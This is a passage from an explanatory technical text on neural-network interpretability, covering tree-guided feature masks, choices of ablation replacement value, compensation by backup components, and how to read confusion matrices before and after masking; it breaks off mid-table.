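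"All to class k" should make the network predict class k for every input. The experimenter follows the path from the root to a leaf labelled k and masks every node along it. The experimenter can also mask a single node higher in the tree, which cuts off a whole branch and every class whose leaves are all on that branch.

"None to class k" and "all class k₁ to class k₂" test necessity, if the additive term isn't responsible for the result. The masked group may still be only some of the features the decision depends on. For example, if the node above the airliner leaf separates airliners from warplanes, its weights show which features matter for that choice. The features that separate airliners from lions may belong to nodes nearer the root, which this mask does not target.

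The "all to class k" mask shows only that an experimenter can steer the output. Every other class fails at once, so the result can't show that any one of them depends on particular features. Class k keeps its correct predictions, just as trucks did when all four features of the toy network were zero. Hada and colleagues point out that replacing the features with one fixed list of values would also send every input to the same leaf of the tree. The term their mask adds can also be large. In their plot of the average feature values for one photograph, grouped by class, the averages are below 0.3 in the original network and above 1.1 under the "all to Siberian husky" mask, a rise that zeroing features cannot produce.

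### The two networks and their trees

Hada and colleagues tested the method on two networks. The first was a VGG-16 retrained to sort 64×64-pixel photographs into 16 ImageNet classes, such as goldfish, lion and school bus. Each class had 1,000 images for training, 100 for validation and 200 for testing. The network misclassified 6.79% of the test images. They split the network after the last convolutional layer, so g consisted of the three fully connected layers that follow.

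The second network was LeNet5, which is much smaller. They trained it on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and it misclassified 0.61% of the 10,000 test images. They cut the network after its second convolutional layer, which has 800 features.

For VGG-16, they started from a complete tree with 127 nodes and ran TAO for 40 passes, repeating this for a range of λ values. They also trained two other kinds of classifier on the same features.

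| Classifier on the VGG-16 features | Features used | Nodes | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own layers (g) | 8,192 | – | 0.2% | 6.79% |
| Oblique tree, λ = 0.01 | 4,423 | 51 | 0% | 7.62% |
| Oblique tree, λ = 1 | 1,366 | 39 | 0% | 7.90% |
| Oblique tree, λ = 33 | 408 | 31 | 1.79% | 9.56% |
| CART tree | 619 | 1,381 | 1.97% | 21.2% |
| Linear model, no penalty | 8,192 | – | 0.52% | 8.04% |
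| Linear model, L1 penalty | about 83% of weights zero | – | 1.12% | 9.84% |

Raising λ from 0.01 to 1 removes more than two-thirds of the features and adds only about nine mistakes on the 3,200 test images. Hada and colleagues built their masks from the tree with λ = 1, which makes about 35 more mistakes than the network. At λ = 33 the tree has exactly one leaf per class, the fewest it can have and still predict all 16 classes.

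The tree chosen for LeNet5 (λ = 20) has 27 nodes and uses 505 of the 800 features. Its test error is 1.67%, which the paper describes as very close to the network's. The difference is about one percentage point, but the tree makes nearly three times as many mistakes as the network.

Each mask zeroed only about 200 of the layer's 8,192 features in VGG-16 and about 40 of 800 in LeNet5, and the masks had the intended effect in the networks on most test images. When the researchers masked the 83% of features that the VGG-16 tree did not use, the network's predictions stayed almost the same, so the tree's 1,366 features were close to sufficient for the whole task.

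Nodes near the root of such a tree tend to use more features than those near the leaves. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, attribute this to the objective. The loss at a node is summed over all the images that reach it, while the penalty on a weight is the same at every node. An extra weight at the root, which handles every image, can therefore prevent more mistakes for the same penalty. They multiply the penalty at each node by nᵅ, where n is the number of training images that reach it. Setting α to 0 gives the original method, and setting it to 1 makes the penalty proportional to the number of images.

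They tested this on a LeNet5 with 400 hidden features that classifies small pictures of clothing. In a tree with α = −0.25, the root used 341 features. In a tree with α = 1, it used 122, although the two trees also had different values of λ. The second tree had 12 leaves for the ten classes and a test error of 11.7%, about one percentage point higher than the network's. The change matters most for "all to class k", because every path starts at the root. "None to class k" uses only the nodes directly above leaves, and these were often sparse already. For example, the node that separates sneakers from bags used 32 features.

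### Other kinds of mimic

The CART tree in the table imitated the network poorly, with 1,381 nodes and about three times the network's test error. The "all to class k" masks that Hada and colleagues built from it failed. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán found a similar gap on the clothing pictures, where the best CART tree had 5,567 nodes and a test error of 23.4%.

Axis-aligned trees have another problem besides low accuracy. If a node tests whether one feature exceeds a positive threshold, setting that feature to zero sends every input down the same branch, but no zeroing can send them down the other. These trees can still be useful for description. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) examines a method that fits a tree in which each node tests one neuron, then extracts rules for when an image contains a human-labelled feature.

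The linear models came much closer to the network's accuracy. But without a penalty, every class used every feature, so there were no small groups to find. With an L1 penalty that made the model about as sparse as the tree, its "all to class k" masks failed for all 16 classes. Its test error was only two points higher than the error of the tree whose masks worked, so accuracy alone probably doesn't explain the failure. More likely, the masks failed because a linear model compares 16 scores at once, and a feature with a small weight for one class may have a large weight for another. A tree splits the problem into two-way choices and fits a separate group of features to each.

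The researchers report only "all to class k" for the other models, so the comparison shows only that the oblique tree is better at finding features that steer the output. A linear model might still do well at finding features that are necessary for a class, which "none to class k" would have tested.

### Does the tree explain the network?

A tree can agree with the network on nearly every image and still reach its answers differently. Hada and colleagues call this a fair criticism of their method, because it is risky to conclude that the network relies heavily on a feature for some class just because the tree does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this "proxy fidelity problem" among the open problems of research on the inner workings of neural networks. A simplified model may omit some of the original's mechanisms or include others that the original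 lacks.

The toy tree has this defect although it classifies every input correctly. Its boat leaf depends on z₃ alone, so "none to boat" zeroes z₃. No boat then reaches the tree's boat leaf, but the network still classifies every boat as a boat because z₄ can substitute for z₃. "None to truck" also fails, because it zeroes z₂, and the network then classifies every bus as a truck while still classifying every truck correctly.

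The L1 penalty makes the first kind of error more likely. When two features carry the same information, the tree can reduce the penalty by using only one of them, and a mask built from that tree leaves the other in place.

Hada and colleagues reply that they use the tree only to design the masks, which they then test in the original network. This is a good answer when a mask works. If zeroing 200 features makes the network fail on airliners and nothing else, that is a fact about the network, even if another tree would have led to a different group.

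The reply is weaker when a mask fails, since the tree may have picked the wrong features or missed a backup feature. It also doesn't extend to conclusions that no one has tested with a mask, such as the claim that a feature is irrelevant because the tree ignores it. Agreement between the tree's predictions and the network's is weak support for such claims. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted simple models to the outputs of networks that predict numerical values. Some matched the network closely but predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on the data, so they had missed what made the network better than simpler models.

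The agreement may also fail to hold on new kinds of input. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to match opening and closing brackets, then simplified part of each model's internal representation. With only four dimensions left in that part, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. A different simplification did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. Hada and colleagues tested their masks on held-out images from the same collections as the training images. Finding out whether the same 200 features matter for drawings of airliners would require running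 the masks on drawings.

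## Choosing the replacement value and allowing for compensation

Whichever method picks the features to mask, the experimenter has to replace each one with a number, because the rest of the network, g, needs a value for every feature. Even the small positive numbers in Hada and colleagues' tree masks are replacement values. The choice of value affects how much damage the mask does, and sometimes which class it damages. Masking can also do misleadingly little damage if other features compensate for the loss.

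### Four replacement values

Most studies replace a masked feature zᵢ with one of these:

- Zero, for every input.
- The mean of zᵢ over a reference set of inputs.
- A resampled value, which is the value of zᵢ on another input drawn at random.
- The optimal constant, which is the fixed number that changes the network's outputs least on average.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the optimal constant as

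a* = argminₐ Eₓ[L(g(z with zᵢ = a), g(z))].

L measures how far the masked network's output is from the unmasked network's output on one input, and Eₓ averages this over all inputs. The optimal constant a* is the value of a that gives the lowest average. No formula gives a*, so the search starts from the mean and adjusts the constant step by step to reduce this average, while the network's weights stay fixed.

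The toy network with buses, trucks and boats shows how much the replacement value can affect the result. For each class, the table gives the number of correct predictions out of 100 when different values replace z₁.

| Replacement for z₁ | Buses | Trucks | Boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (no mask) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| zero | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| mean, classes equally common (1/3) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
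| mean, 60% of reference inputs are buses (0.6) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| resampled, classes equally common | about 33 | about 67 | 100 |
| mean of the input's own true class | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Buses and trucks both have z₂ = 1, so replacing z₁ with a constant a gives both of them a bus score of 2a + 2. This exceeds the truck score of 3 when a is above 0.5. Because only z₁ separates buses from trucks, no constant can keep both classes correct, and the choice of a determines which one fails. An experimenter who used 0.6 would conclude that "truck" depends on z₁ and "bus" does not. The optimal constant can have the same problem, because it minimises an average over all inputs and may favour the more common class. The reference set should contain equal numbers of each class.

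The last row of the table shows a more serious mistake, which is to replace z₁ with its mean over the input's true class. The experimenter has to look up the true class to choose the replacement value, so that value gives the network the label. Every bus gets a 1 and every truck gets a 0, which makes the mask appear harmless. In a real network, such a mask could raise accuracy, because averaging removes the variation within a class that causes some mistakes. Fitting an optimal constant on inputs from a single class leaks the label in the same way.

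Li and Janson had to avoid a less obvious leak in their own experiments on sentences. They computed a separate mean for each position but pooled the later positions, because only the longest sentence reached the last one and the mean there would have been that sentence's own value.

### Deletion and spoofing

A replacement value can disrupt a network's decision in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information the network was using about the input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of features that did not occur in training. An experimenter testing whether a decision depends on a feature wants to measure only the effect of deletion.

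In their example, a network has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If it lost this information and responded sensibly, it would give each answer a probability of 50%. If it instead receives the component's value from the other input, it gives the wrong answer a probability of 100%. KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, gives a loss of log 2 (about 0.69) in the first case and an infinite loss in the second.

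Zero can be misleading in this way. Suppose a network sorts photographs into day and night using one feature, z, which measures brightness. It is 6 for every day photograph and 2 for every night photograph, and g computes

day = z; night = 8 − z.

Both decisions depend equally on z, but setting z to zero would make it look as if only "day" depended on brightness. Every photograph would score 0 for day and 8 for night, a larger margin for night than any real night photograph gives, since those score 2 for day and 6 for night. The confusion matrix would show every day photograph misclassified and every night photograph still classified correctly. Setting z to 8 would give the opposite result. Setting z to its mean, 4, shows that both decisions depend on it equally, because both classes then score 4.

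If the network converts its scores to probabilities with softmax, the average KL divergence from the unmasked output is 3.91 when z is replaced with zero and 0.60 when it is replaced with 4, which is also the optimal constant. So spoofing accounts for about 85% of the divergence caused by zeroing z.

Li and Janson prove that the optimal constant gives the smallest average loss among replacements that don't depend on the input. Let h(a) be the average loss when the constant a replaces the feature on every input, and let a* be the constant that minimizes h. Replacing the feature with zero or its mean gives a loss of h(0) or h(mean), and neither can be below h(a*). A resampled value varies, but it is independent of the input it goes into, so its expected loss is an average of h(a) over the values drawn. Every h(a) in that average is at least h(a*), so the average is too.

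Each of these replacements removes all the information the feature carries about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above h(a*) to spoofing. Some spoofing may remain even at a*, since every possible value of a feature may be weak evidence for something. Li and Janson also show that the mean is the best constant if g is linear in the feature and the loss is the squared distance between outputs. Most networks are far from linear after the cut, so the mean can be a poor choice.

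To measure the difference in practice, they tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences in which two named people go to a shop and one gives something to the other. The model had to complete each sentence with the recipient's name. They masked each of 156 components in turn: 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 feed-forward blocks, which process each word separately. They also tried a counterfactual replacement, the component's value on the same sentence with other names.

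| Replacement | Optimal loss gap as a share of this one (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

The loss gap is the average difference between the masked and unmasked outputs. By the paper's definition, spoofing accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the loss gap from zeroing the median component and two-thirds of the gap from replacing it with its mean. Zeroing also ranked the components differently from the other methods, so an experimenter who used it would reach partly different conclusions about which ones matter most.

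The proportions may be smaller for single features. Each component in this test outputs a list of numbers, and fitting a constant for each number gives much more room to reduce the loss than fitting the one constant a single feature needs.

### When zero is a reasonable choice

Many classifiers replace negative feature values with zero, so g receives many zeros during training. A class-selective feature may also already be zero for most inputs outside its class. Masking it with zero does not change the classifier's output for those inputs, which keeps off-target changes small.

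But a zero in such a feature still means that its pattern is absent. When zeroing z₁ makes the toy network classify a bus as a truck, the experiment shows that the network fails to recognise a bus when this pattern is missing. It doesn't show what the network would output with no information about whether the pattern is present.

Li and Janson point out that dropout makes zero a more neutral replacement value, because later layers learn during training that a zero may mean a unit is switched off. But dropout also encourages the network to duplicate information. Zero is least suitable for features whose values are rarely near zero, such as brightness in the example.

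### How much the choice changes the result

Two studies from 2026 compared replacement values directly. In one of them, *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a language model with the GPT-2 small architecture and identified the components that contributed most to each predicted word. Replacing these components with zero changed 81% of predictions, compared with 74% for the mean and 75% for resampled values. Replacing all the other components instead preserved 33% of predictions with zero, but only 5% with the mean and 3% with resampled values.

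The replacement value had little effect on the test of necessity but a large effect on the test of sufficiency. Oskin explains that most of the model's components lower the predicted word's score. Zeroing everything outside the chosen set also removes this downward effect, so the score can be higher than in the intact model. Reporting only the result with zero would therefore overstate how much the set can do alone.

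Small sufficient sets can also exist when the background is not zero. Oskin also searched for such sets from scratch under two backgrounds, zero and an estimate of the ordinary signal that the removed components would have passed along. The sets had a median size of 16 components with the zero background and 18 with the estimate. However, a set that is sufficient with one background may not be sufficient with another.

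Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroed weights instead of features and examined the resulting language errors. They mainly compared damage to attention with damage to feed-forward layers. To check whether the choice of zero affected the results, they repeated part of the experiment on one model, replacing the weights with three kinds of mean. The mean of the whole weight matrix gave a similar contrast between the two kinds of damage (a cosine similarity of 0.81 to the result with zero, where 1 means the same pattern). The similarity fell to 0.38 with row means and 0.40 with column means.

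The good agreement for the overall mean is weak evidence that the replacement value doesn't matter. The means were so close to zero that their total size was only 0.2% of the total size of the weights they replaced, so replacing weights with the mean was almost the same as replacing them with zero. Roll and colleagues draw only a narrow conclusion from the check. Comparing two replacement values is informative only if the values differ enough to affect the network differently.

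### Features that can substitute for each other

A good replacement value keeps an experimenter from overstating dependence, but masking can also understate it. In the toy network, the boat decision survives the loss of z₃ or z₄ because the other feature still adds 4 to the boat score, enough to beat the truck score of 3. If each feature added only 2, losing either one would change the decision. Duplicate features therefore hide dependence only when the class's winning margin is larger than the contribution of one of them.

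An experimenter can detect this by comparing joint and single removals. If d is the drop in correct predictions for a class, the interaction between features i and j is

I = d(i and j) − d(i) − d(j).

For boats, masking z₃ or z₄ alone loses no predictions and masking both loses all 100, so I = 100. For buses, masking z₁ alone, z₂ alone or both loses 100 predictions, so I = 100 − 100 − 100 = −100. A positive interaction suggests that the features can substitute for each other, and a negative one suggests that the decision depends on both.

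Positive interactions are common in real networks. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) trained small networks on digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. They found that removing one neuron often had a negligible effect, but removing many together often did more damage than the sum of the single removals. Meyes and colleagues found the same with pairs of neurons.

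The fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 500 neurons. Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the most informative ones before the network could no longer classify, even though 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance. In the third hidden layer, only about 70 of the layer's 250 neurons were active in a way that carried information about the class. Removing those 70 disabled the network, while removing all the others had almost no effect. Masking 50 neurons could therefore give very different results in these two neighbouring layers. These figures are for accuracy over all classes, so they don't show which classes had spare features.

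Amjad and colleagues also describe a case where masking shows that neurons matter but measures of their individual activity do not. Suppose two neurons are each either on or off, and the class is A when exactly one of them is on and B otherwise. Each neuron is on equally often for both classes, so its activity alone can't be used to predict the class. But setting either neuron to zero reduces the network's accuracy to chance.

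### Later layers that offset the loss

If g contains several more layers, features in those layers may also act as substitutes, changing in a way that preserves the decision. This can't happen if g is a single linear layer, since each feature then adds a fixed multiple of its value to each score. Most of the evidence for this effect comes from language models, where researchers call it self-repair.

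In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer at a time and found that another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They also found that late feed-forward layers lower the score of the most likely word.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much a model compensates for the removal of individual attention heads. They first calculated how much a head adds directly to the score of the correct next word. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, other parts of the model have made up the remaining 0.3. On ordinary text, the model compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the model did better without the head. They concluded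 that the compensation was unlikely to have a single explanation.

They identified two causes of the repair. One is normalisation, which divides a layer's numbers by their overall size. Removing a head usually makes this size smaller, so normalisation scales up whatever remains. They estimate that this accounts for possibly 30% of the repair. The effect of normalisation also depends on the replacement value. Zeroing one head raised the score of the correct word on some inputs, although the head had been supporting that word. The other cause is a small number of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and have less to cancel once the head is removed.

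Normalisation just before the output scales all the scores by the same positive number. This can distort a measured drop in one score, but it doesn't change which score is highest, so the confusion matrix stays the same. Normalisation in earlier layers can affect both the measured drop and the confusion matrix.

Oskin found compensation of a similar size when removing groups of components. Removing the 4, 16 or 64 largest contributors to a word lowered its score by only 42% to 50% of their combined contributions.

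In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) attribute the missing part to dormant backups, components that become important only when others fail. They used the same name-completion task in GPT-2 small, where earlier research had identified three heads that supply the right name and eight backups. In the intact model, the right name scored 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing the three main heads changed this margin by only 0.28. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

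Their method finds such backups without testing every combination:

1. Remove each candidate from the intact model and measure the effect on the output.
2. Remove the main set and keep it out.
3. Remove each candidate again, and measure the effect relative to the model without the main set.
4. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown.

In the toy network, the effect of masking z₄ grows from 0 boats to 100 once z₃ is masked. In GPT-2 small, the ranking separated the eight backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did about as much damage, the AUC fell to 0.40, so the backups were specific to the main heads. They also removed the main heads while keeping the outputs of the heads they had found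 the same as in the intact model. The margin then dropped sharply, which confirms that changes in those heads had been preserving the answer.

### Compensation as an existing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a component that seems to switch on as a backup is usually an opposing component with less to oppose. They had four language models judge factual statements as true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the values of these core neurons gradually rather than just removing them.

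Their scale for these changes works as follows. Let a be the core neuron's value on a statement and a′ its value on the partner, with midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and difference Δ = a′ − a. Replacing a with any value v then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its own value, a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it doesn't distinguish the two statements, and a dose of −1 gives it its partner's value.

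In the brightness example, a day photograph has a = 6 and a′ = 2, so m = 4 and Δ = −4. Setting z to zero gives a dose of 2 × 4/(−4) = −2, which goes beyond a complete swap with a night photograph. For a night photograph, Δ is 4 and the dose is +2, so setting z to zero strengthens the original signal instead of removing it. Setting z to the mean gives a dose of 0 for both photographs.

Real pairs are less regular. Ahmad and colleagues found that using the mean gave a dose near 0 on average. When a pair had similar core values, however, Δ was close to zero, and doses were as large as 5.1 in either direction. A resampled value gives a dose near 1 if it comes from the same class and near −1 if it comes from the other. With these replacements, the dose therefore varies from input to input without the experimenter choosing it.

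They then measured how much other components further on in the model contribute to the verdict at each dose. The contribution of a component r followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

"Own" is the component's contribution when the core carries no information about the verdict, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. If own is 1 and γ is −2, the component contributes −1 in the intact model, 1 at a dose of 0 and 3 at a dose of −1. It opposes the correct verdict in the intact model and supports it once the core's signal is gone. Someone who compared only the intact and masked models might think that a backup had switched on, although the component followed the same rule throughout. With a real switch, the contribution would stay flat until the signal fell below some level, and then rise.

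Of the 81 downstream directions they tested (single neurons or fixed combinations of activity), 68 followed the law. Of these, 52 had a negative γ and counteracted the core, while 16 had a positive γ and passed its signal on. To count as following the law, a direction needed a slope reliably different from zero, which shows that it responds to the core but not that the response is linear. Linearity was checked separately, and lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

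This account is simpler than Rushing and Nanda's. Some of the noise they saw could come from doses that varied between inputs, and the cancelling neurons they found are effectively counterweights. They attributed possibly 30% of self-repair to normalisation, but it explained at most 4.5% of the response in the true-or-false task. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the GPT-2 name-completion task, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all seven as counterweights.

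The results of Gong and colleagues fit both explanations. Their ranking picks out components whose removal matters more once the main heads are gone, which can be true of either a counterweight or a dormant backup. The evidence for existing counterweights is good in the true-or-false task, but it comes mainly from one kind of question, and from directions chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that components that actually switch on may exist elsewhere. Under either explanation, a single mask can make a decision seem less dependent on the masked features than it is.

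### Checks before calling a feature unnecessary

When a mask has no effect, an experimenter should first repeat the test with a clearly different replacement value, such as the mean over a balanced reference set instead of zero. If the results differ, the experimenter can fit the optimal constant to measure how much damage remains when spoofing is minimized. The inputs used to compute the mean or fit the constant should be separate from the test inputs.

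The next check is to apply the mask at several strengths. With a strength s between 0 and 1 and a replacement value r, the feature becomes

(1 − s)zᵢ + s·r.

Masking z₁ with zero in the toy network lowers a bus's score from 4 to 2 as s rises from 0 to 1, and the prediction changes to truck once s passes 0.5. Masking z₃ lowers a boat's score from 8 to 4, which shrinks its lead over truck from 5 to 1 but never changes the prediction. The boat decision therefore uses z₃, which is visible in the scores but not in the confusion matrix. Oskin recommends measuring the lead over the strongest competitor instead of the raw score, because the lead stays the same when all scores change by the same amount.

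The most direct way to look for substitutes is to mask features jointly. Good candidates to add to the first set are features with similar activity, or features whose effect grows when the first set is already masked. Larger masks tend to do more damage whatever they contain, so each joint mask needs to be compared with matched random masks. If g has several layers, the experimenter can also hold later features at their unmasked values, as Gong and colleagues did, to see whether changes in those features were hiding the damage.

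Even if a class survives all these checks, the experimenter can call the feature unnecessary only for the replacement values, strengths and combinations tried.

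## Reading the confusion matrices before and after masking

The experimenter runs the held-out images with and without the mask, which gives two predictions per image. A confusion matrix sorts these predictions by class, and the experimenter has to decide what its rows represent.

### True classes or original predictions

The experimenter needs two confusion matrices, one for the unmasked network and one for the masked network. If the rows are the true classes, comparing a class's row in the two matrices shows whether the mask made the network worse at recognising that class.

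If the rows are the unmasked network's predictions and the columns are the masked network's, one matrix is enough to compare them. Any image off the diagonal is one whose prediction changed. This matrix shows which decisions depend on the masked features, whether or not those decisions were correct. It also works for images without labels.

Whether the rows of the matrix show true classes or original predictions matters for images that the network misclassified before masking. Suppose the unmasked network classifies a photograph of a bus as a truck, and the mask changes the answer to bus. This counts as a gain for buses if the rows show true classes, but as a loss for trucks if they show original predictions. Original predictions are better for finding out what "truck" decisions depend on, because the network did make such a decision here. True classes are better for measuring how well the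 network still recognises trucks.

In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) train a linear classifier on the activity of a hidden layer and build a confusion matrix from its outputs. They face a similar choice between training it on the true classes and training it on the network's own predictions. With the true classes, the classifier's accuracy measures how well the layer separates them. They prefer the network's predictions for interpreting the network because accuracy then follows what the network has learned about each class.

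Hada and colleagues group the rows of their confusion matrices by true class for the unmasked networks and by original prediction for the masked ones. Their VGG-16 misclassified some test images, so the "lion" row of a masked matrix may contain a few images of other animals.

### The difference matrix

Let N(i, j) be the number of images of true class i that the unmasked network assigns to class j, and let N′(i, j) be the same count for the masked network. The difference matrix is

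D(i, j) = N′(i, j) − N(i, j).

If the classes have different numbers of images, the experimenter first divides each row by its total. In a hypothetical example, a network has three classes with 200 test images each, and the mask is meant to affect class A.

| True class | Before: A, B, C | After: A, B, C | Difference: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 186, 10, 4 | 62, 126, 12 | −124, +116, +8 |
| B | 8, 188, 4 | 3, 192, 5 | −5, +4, +1 |
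| C | 4, 6, 190 | 3, 9, 188 | −1, +3, −2 |

After masking, the diagonal entry for class A, which counts the images of A that the network classifies correctly, drops by 124. Recall for A, the share of its images classified correctly, falls from 93% to 31%.

Of the 124 lost images, the network classifies 116 as B and 8 as C after masking. Before masking, B already accounted for 10 of its 14 mistakes on A. At that rate, about 89 of the lost images would have been classified as B.

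Class B gains 4 correct predictions and class C loses 2. Both off-target changes are small compared with class A's loss of 124, so masking mainly harms predictions for A.

Per-class accuracy, which is the same as recall, would be misleading on its own for B. Masking raises B's recall from 94% to 96%, but it lowers B's precision, the share of images assigned to B that belong there, from 92% (188 of 204) to 59% (192 of 327).

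Of the 123 extra images in B's column, 116 come from A, so B's precision falls mostly because of the same errors that lower A's recall. To measure off-target change, the experimenter should look along the rows of the other classes, not down their columns.

The difference matrix also shows only net changes. The counts in B's row before and after masking could result from as few as 5 changed predictions, or from 20 if the mask corrected all 12 original mistakes and caused 8 new ones. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the predictions image by image, which is another reason to make the matrix with original predictions in the rows.

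### Why a gain for one class need not mean opposition

A classifier assigns every image to one of its classes, with no option for "none of these". When a mask removes the evidence for class A, the classifier must therefore assign the images of A to other classes. If more of them are assigned to class B, that doesn't show that the masked features had been lowering B's score.

Suppose the masked features add 3 to the score for A and do not affect the other scores.

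| Image of | Scores before: A, B, C | Prediction | Scores after: A, B, C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3, 1 | A | 2, 3, 1 | B |
| B | 4, 3, 1 | A | 1, 3, 1 | B |

After masking, the network classifies the image of A as B, which lowers B's precision. It also classifies the image of B that it had mistaken for A as B, which raises B's recall. B's score does not change for either image. The toy network with buses, trucks and boats is an even clearer example, because masking z₁ sends all 100 buses to "truck" although the truck score is constant. To show that features oppose B, an experimenter would need to find that masking them raises B's score relative to classes other than A.

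The conclusion in Flovik's *SALVE* (2025) needs this check. Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder on a ten-class image classifier. The autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's activity with only a few active elements at a time. He then edited the classifier's final weights to suppress or strengthen single learned features. This differs from masking but also allows a comparison of confusion matrices. Suppressing the main "church" feature lowered accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on other classes.

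Another feature responded to towers in pictures of both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, left it largely unchanged on churches and slightly raised it on chain saws. Strengthening the feature lowered accuracy on chain saws, and Flovik concludes that the feature inhibits the "chain saw" decision.

But the same results would appear if the feature only supported "petrol pump" and the network mistook a few chain saws for petrol pumps. Suppressing the feature would then correct those errors, and strengthening it would cause more of them. Measuring the chain saw score would help distinguish the two explanations.

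Kawamura and colleagues publish the original confusion matrix for their music test next to the changes caused by zeroing, so a reader can look for losses and gains in the same row. The unmasked model already classified classical music and jazz perfectly, and the genres that improved after zeroing were country and pop. The researchers suggest that the model had misclassified some songs because it relied too heavily on the zeroed neurons. The off-diagonal cells in the country and pop rows show which genres the model had assigned those songs to. The collection has only 100 recordings per genre, so a single recording changes a genre's accuracy by at least one percentage point.

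The network's confidence can also help show why images moved from A to B. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports that networks trained to forget one class assigned its images to the remaining classes with much lower confidence than they had for those classes' own images. Forgetting changes the weights, so masking may not have the same effect, but an experimenter can make the same comparison. Low confidence in the images that moved from A to B would suggest that the network chose B mainly because A's score fell.

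Column totals help to identify a default class. Fröhlich and colleagues use the term "hubs" for classes that a network wrongly predicts for images from many other classes. After one pass through the training data, for example, their network assigned many images to "computer keyboard", "sea" and "possum". If masks for several unrelated classes move images into the same column, that column's class is probably a default, and we can learn little about any particular mask from the images the class gains.

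### Confusion in one direction

When masking causes a class to lose images, the network often assigns them to another class that uses some of the same features. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced the final layer of an ImageNet classifier with a sparse linear one. The original layer used 2,048 features for every class, but about 20 to 30 per class were enough for nearly the same accuracy. They found that pairs of classes that shared more features were confused more often. For example, a network mistook piers and suspension bridges for each other 16% of the time in one direction and 24% in the other.

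This suggests a way to predict which classes the network will assign images to after masking. Masking the features that only "pier" uses leaves the features it shares with "suspension bridge" in place, so many of the pier images that the network no longer classifies correctly should be classified as suspension bridges. Wong and colleagues did not test this prediction. Their result is a correlation, and they measured the confusion within a pair of classes by the larger of its two cells, which discards the direction of the confusion.

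A masking test must count the errors in each direction separately. In the invented example, the mask raises the number of A images classified as B from 10 to 126 and lowers the number of B images classified as A from 8 to 3. Averaging the two cells gives 9 before masking and 64.5 after, as if both kinds of error had increased. Taking the larger cell gives 10 and 126, which also hides the fall from 8 to 3.

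Even without a mask, confusion between two classes often runs in one direction. Fröhlich and colleagues found that an early part of their network mistook flatfish for men but not the reverse, because many of the flatfish photographs show an angler holding up his catch.

Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, compared how people and image classifiers confused distorted photographs from 16 categories. People mistook one class for the other more often than the reverse in 71% of class pairs, and the networks did so in 54%. Among those pairs, however, the average difference between the two directions was about 14 percentage points in the networks and only 4 in people.

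They also tested the common practice of making a confusion matrix symmetric before analysing it. For each matrix, they estimated a curve relating the system's errors to the information its answers carry about the true class. In about 90% of cases, the slope of this curve became more uneven when the matrix was made symmetric. The change was largest for the network whose errors were most concentrated. This matters for masking because a successful mask makes the network assign many examples of one class to another, so its errors are highly concentrated.

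In the networks, the class that received the most errors also tended to change from one kind of distortion to another. It may also change with the value that replaces the masked features. Before concluding that a network treats A as similar to B, an experimenter should check that the lost images are still classified as B when a different replacement value is used.

### The masked VGG-16 and LeNet5

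The mimic-tree masks described earlier were designed to produce particular confusion matrices. Suppose each class has one leaf in the tree, A and B are siblings, and C is elsewhere. In the ideal results below, rows are the original predictions and each cell gives its share of the row.

| Original prediction | No mask: A, B, C | None to A: A, B, C | All A to B: A, B, C | All to A: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
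| A | 1, 0, 0 | 0, p, 1 − p | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
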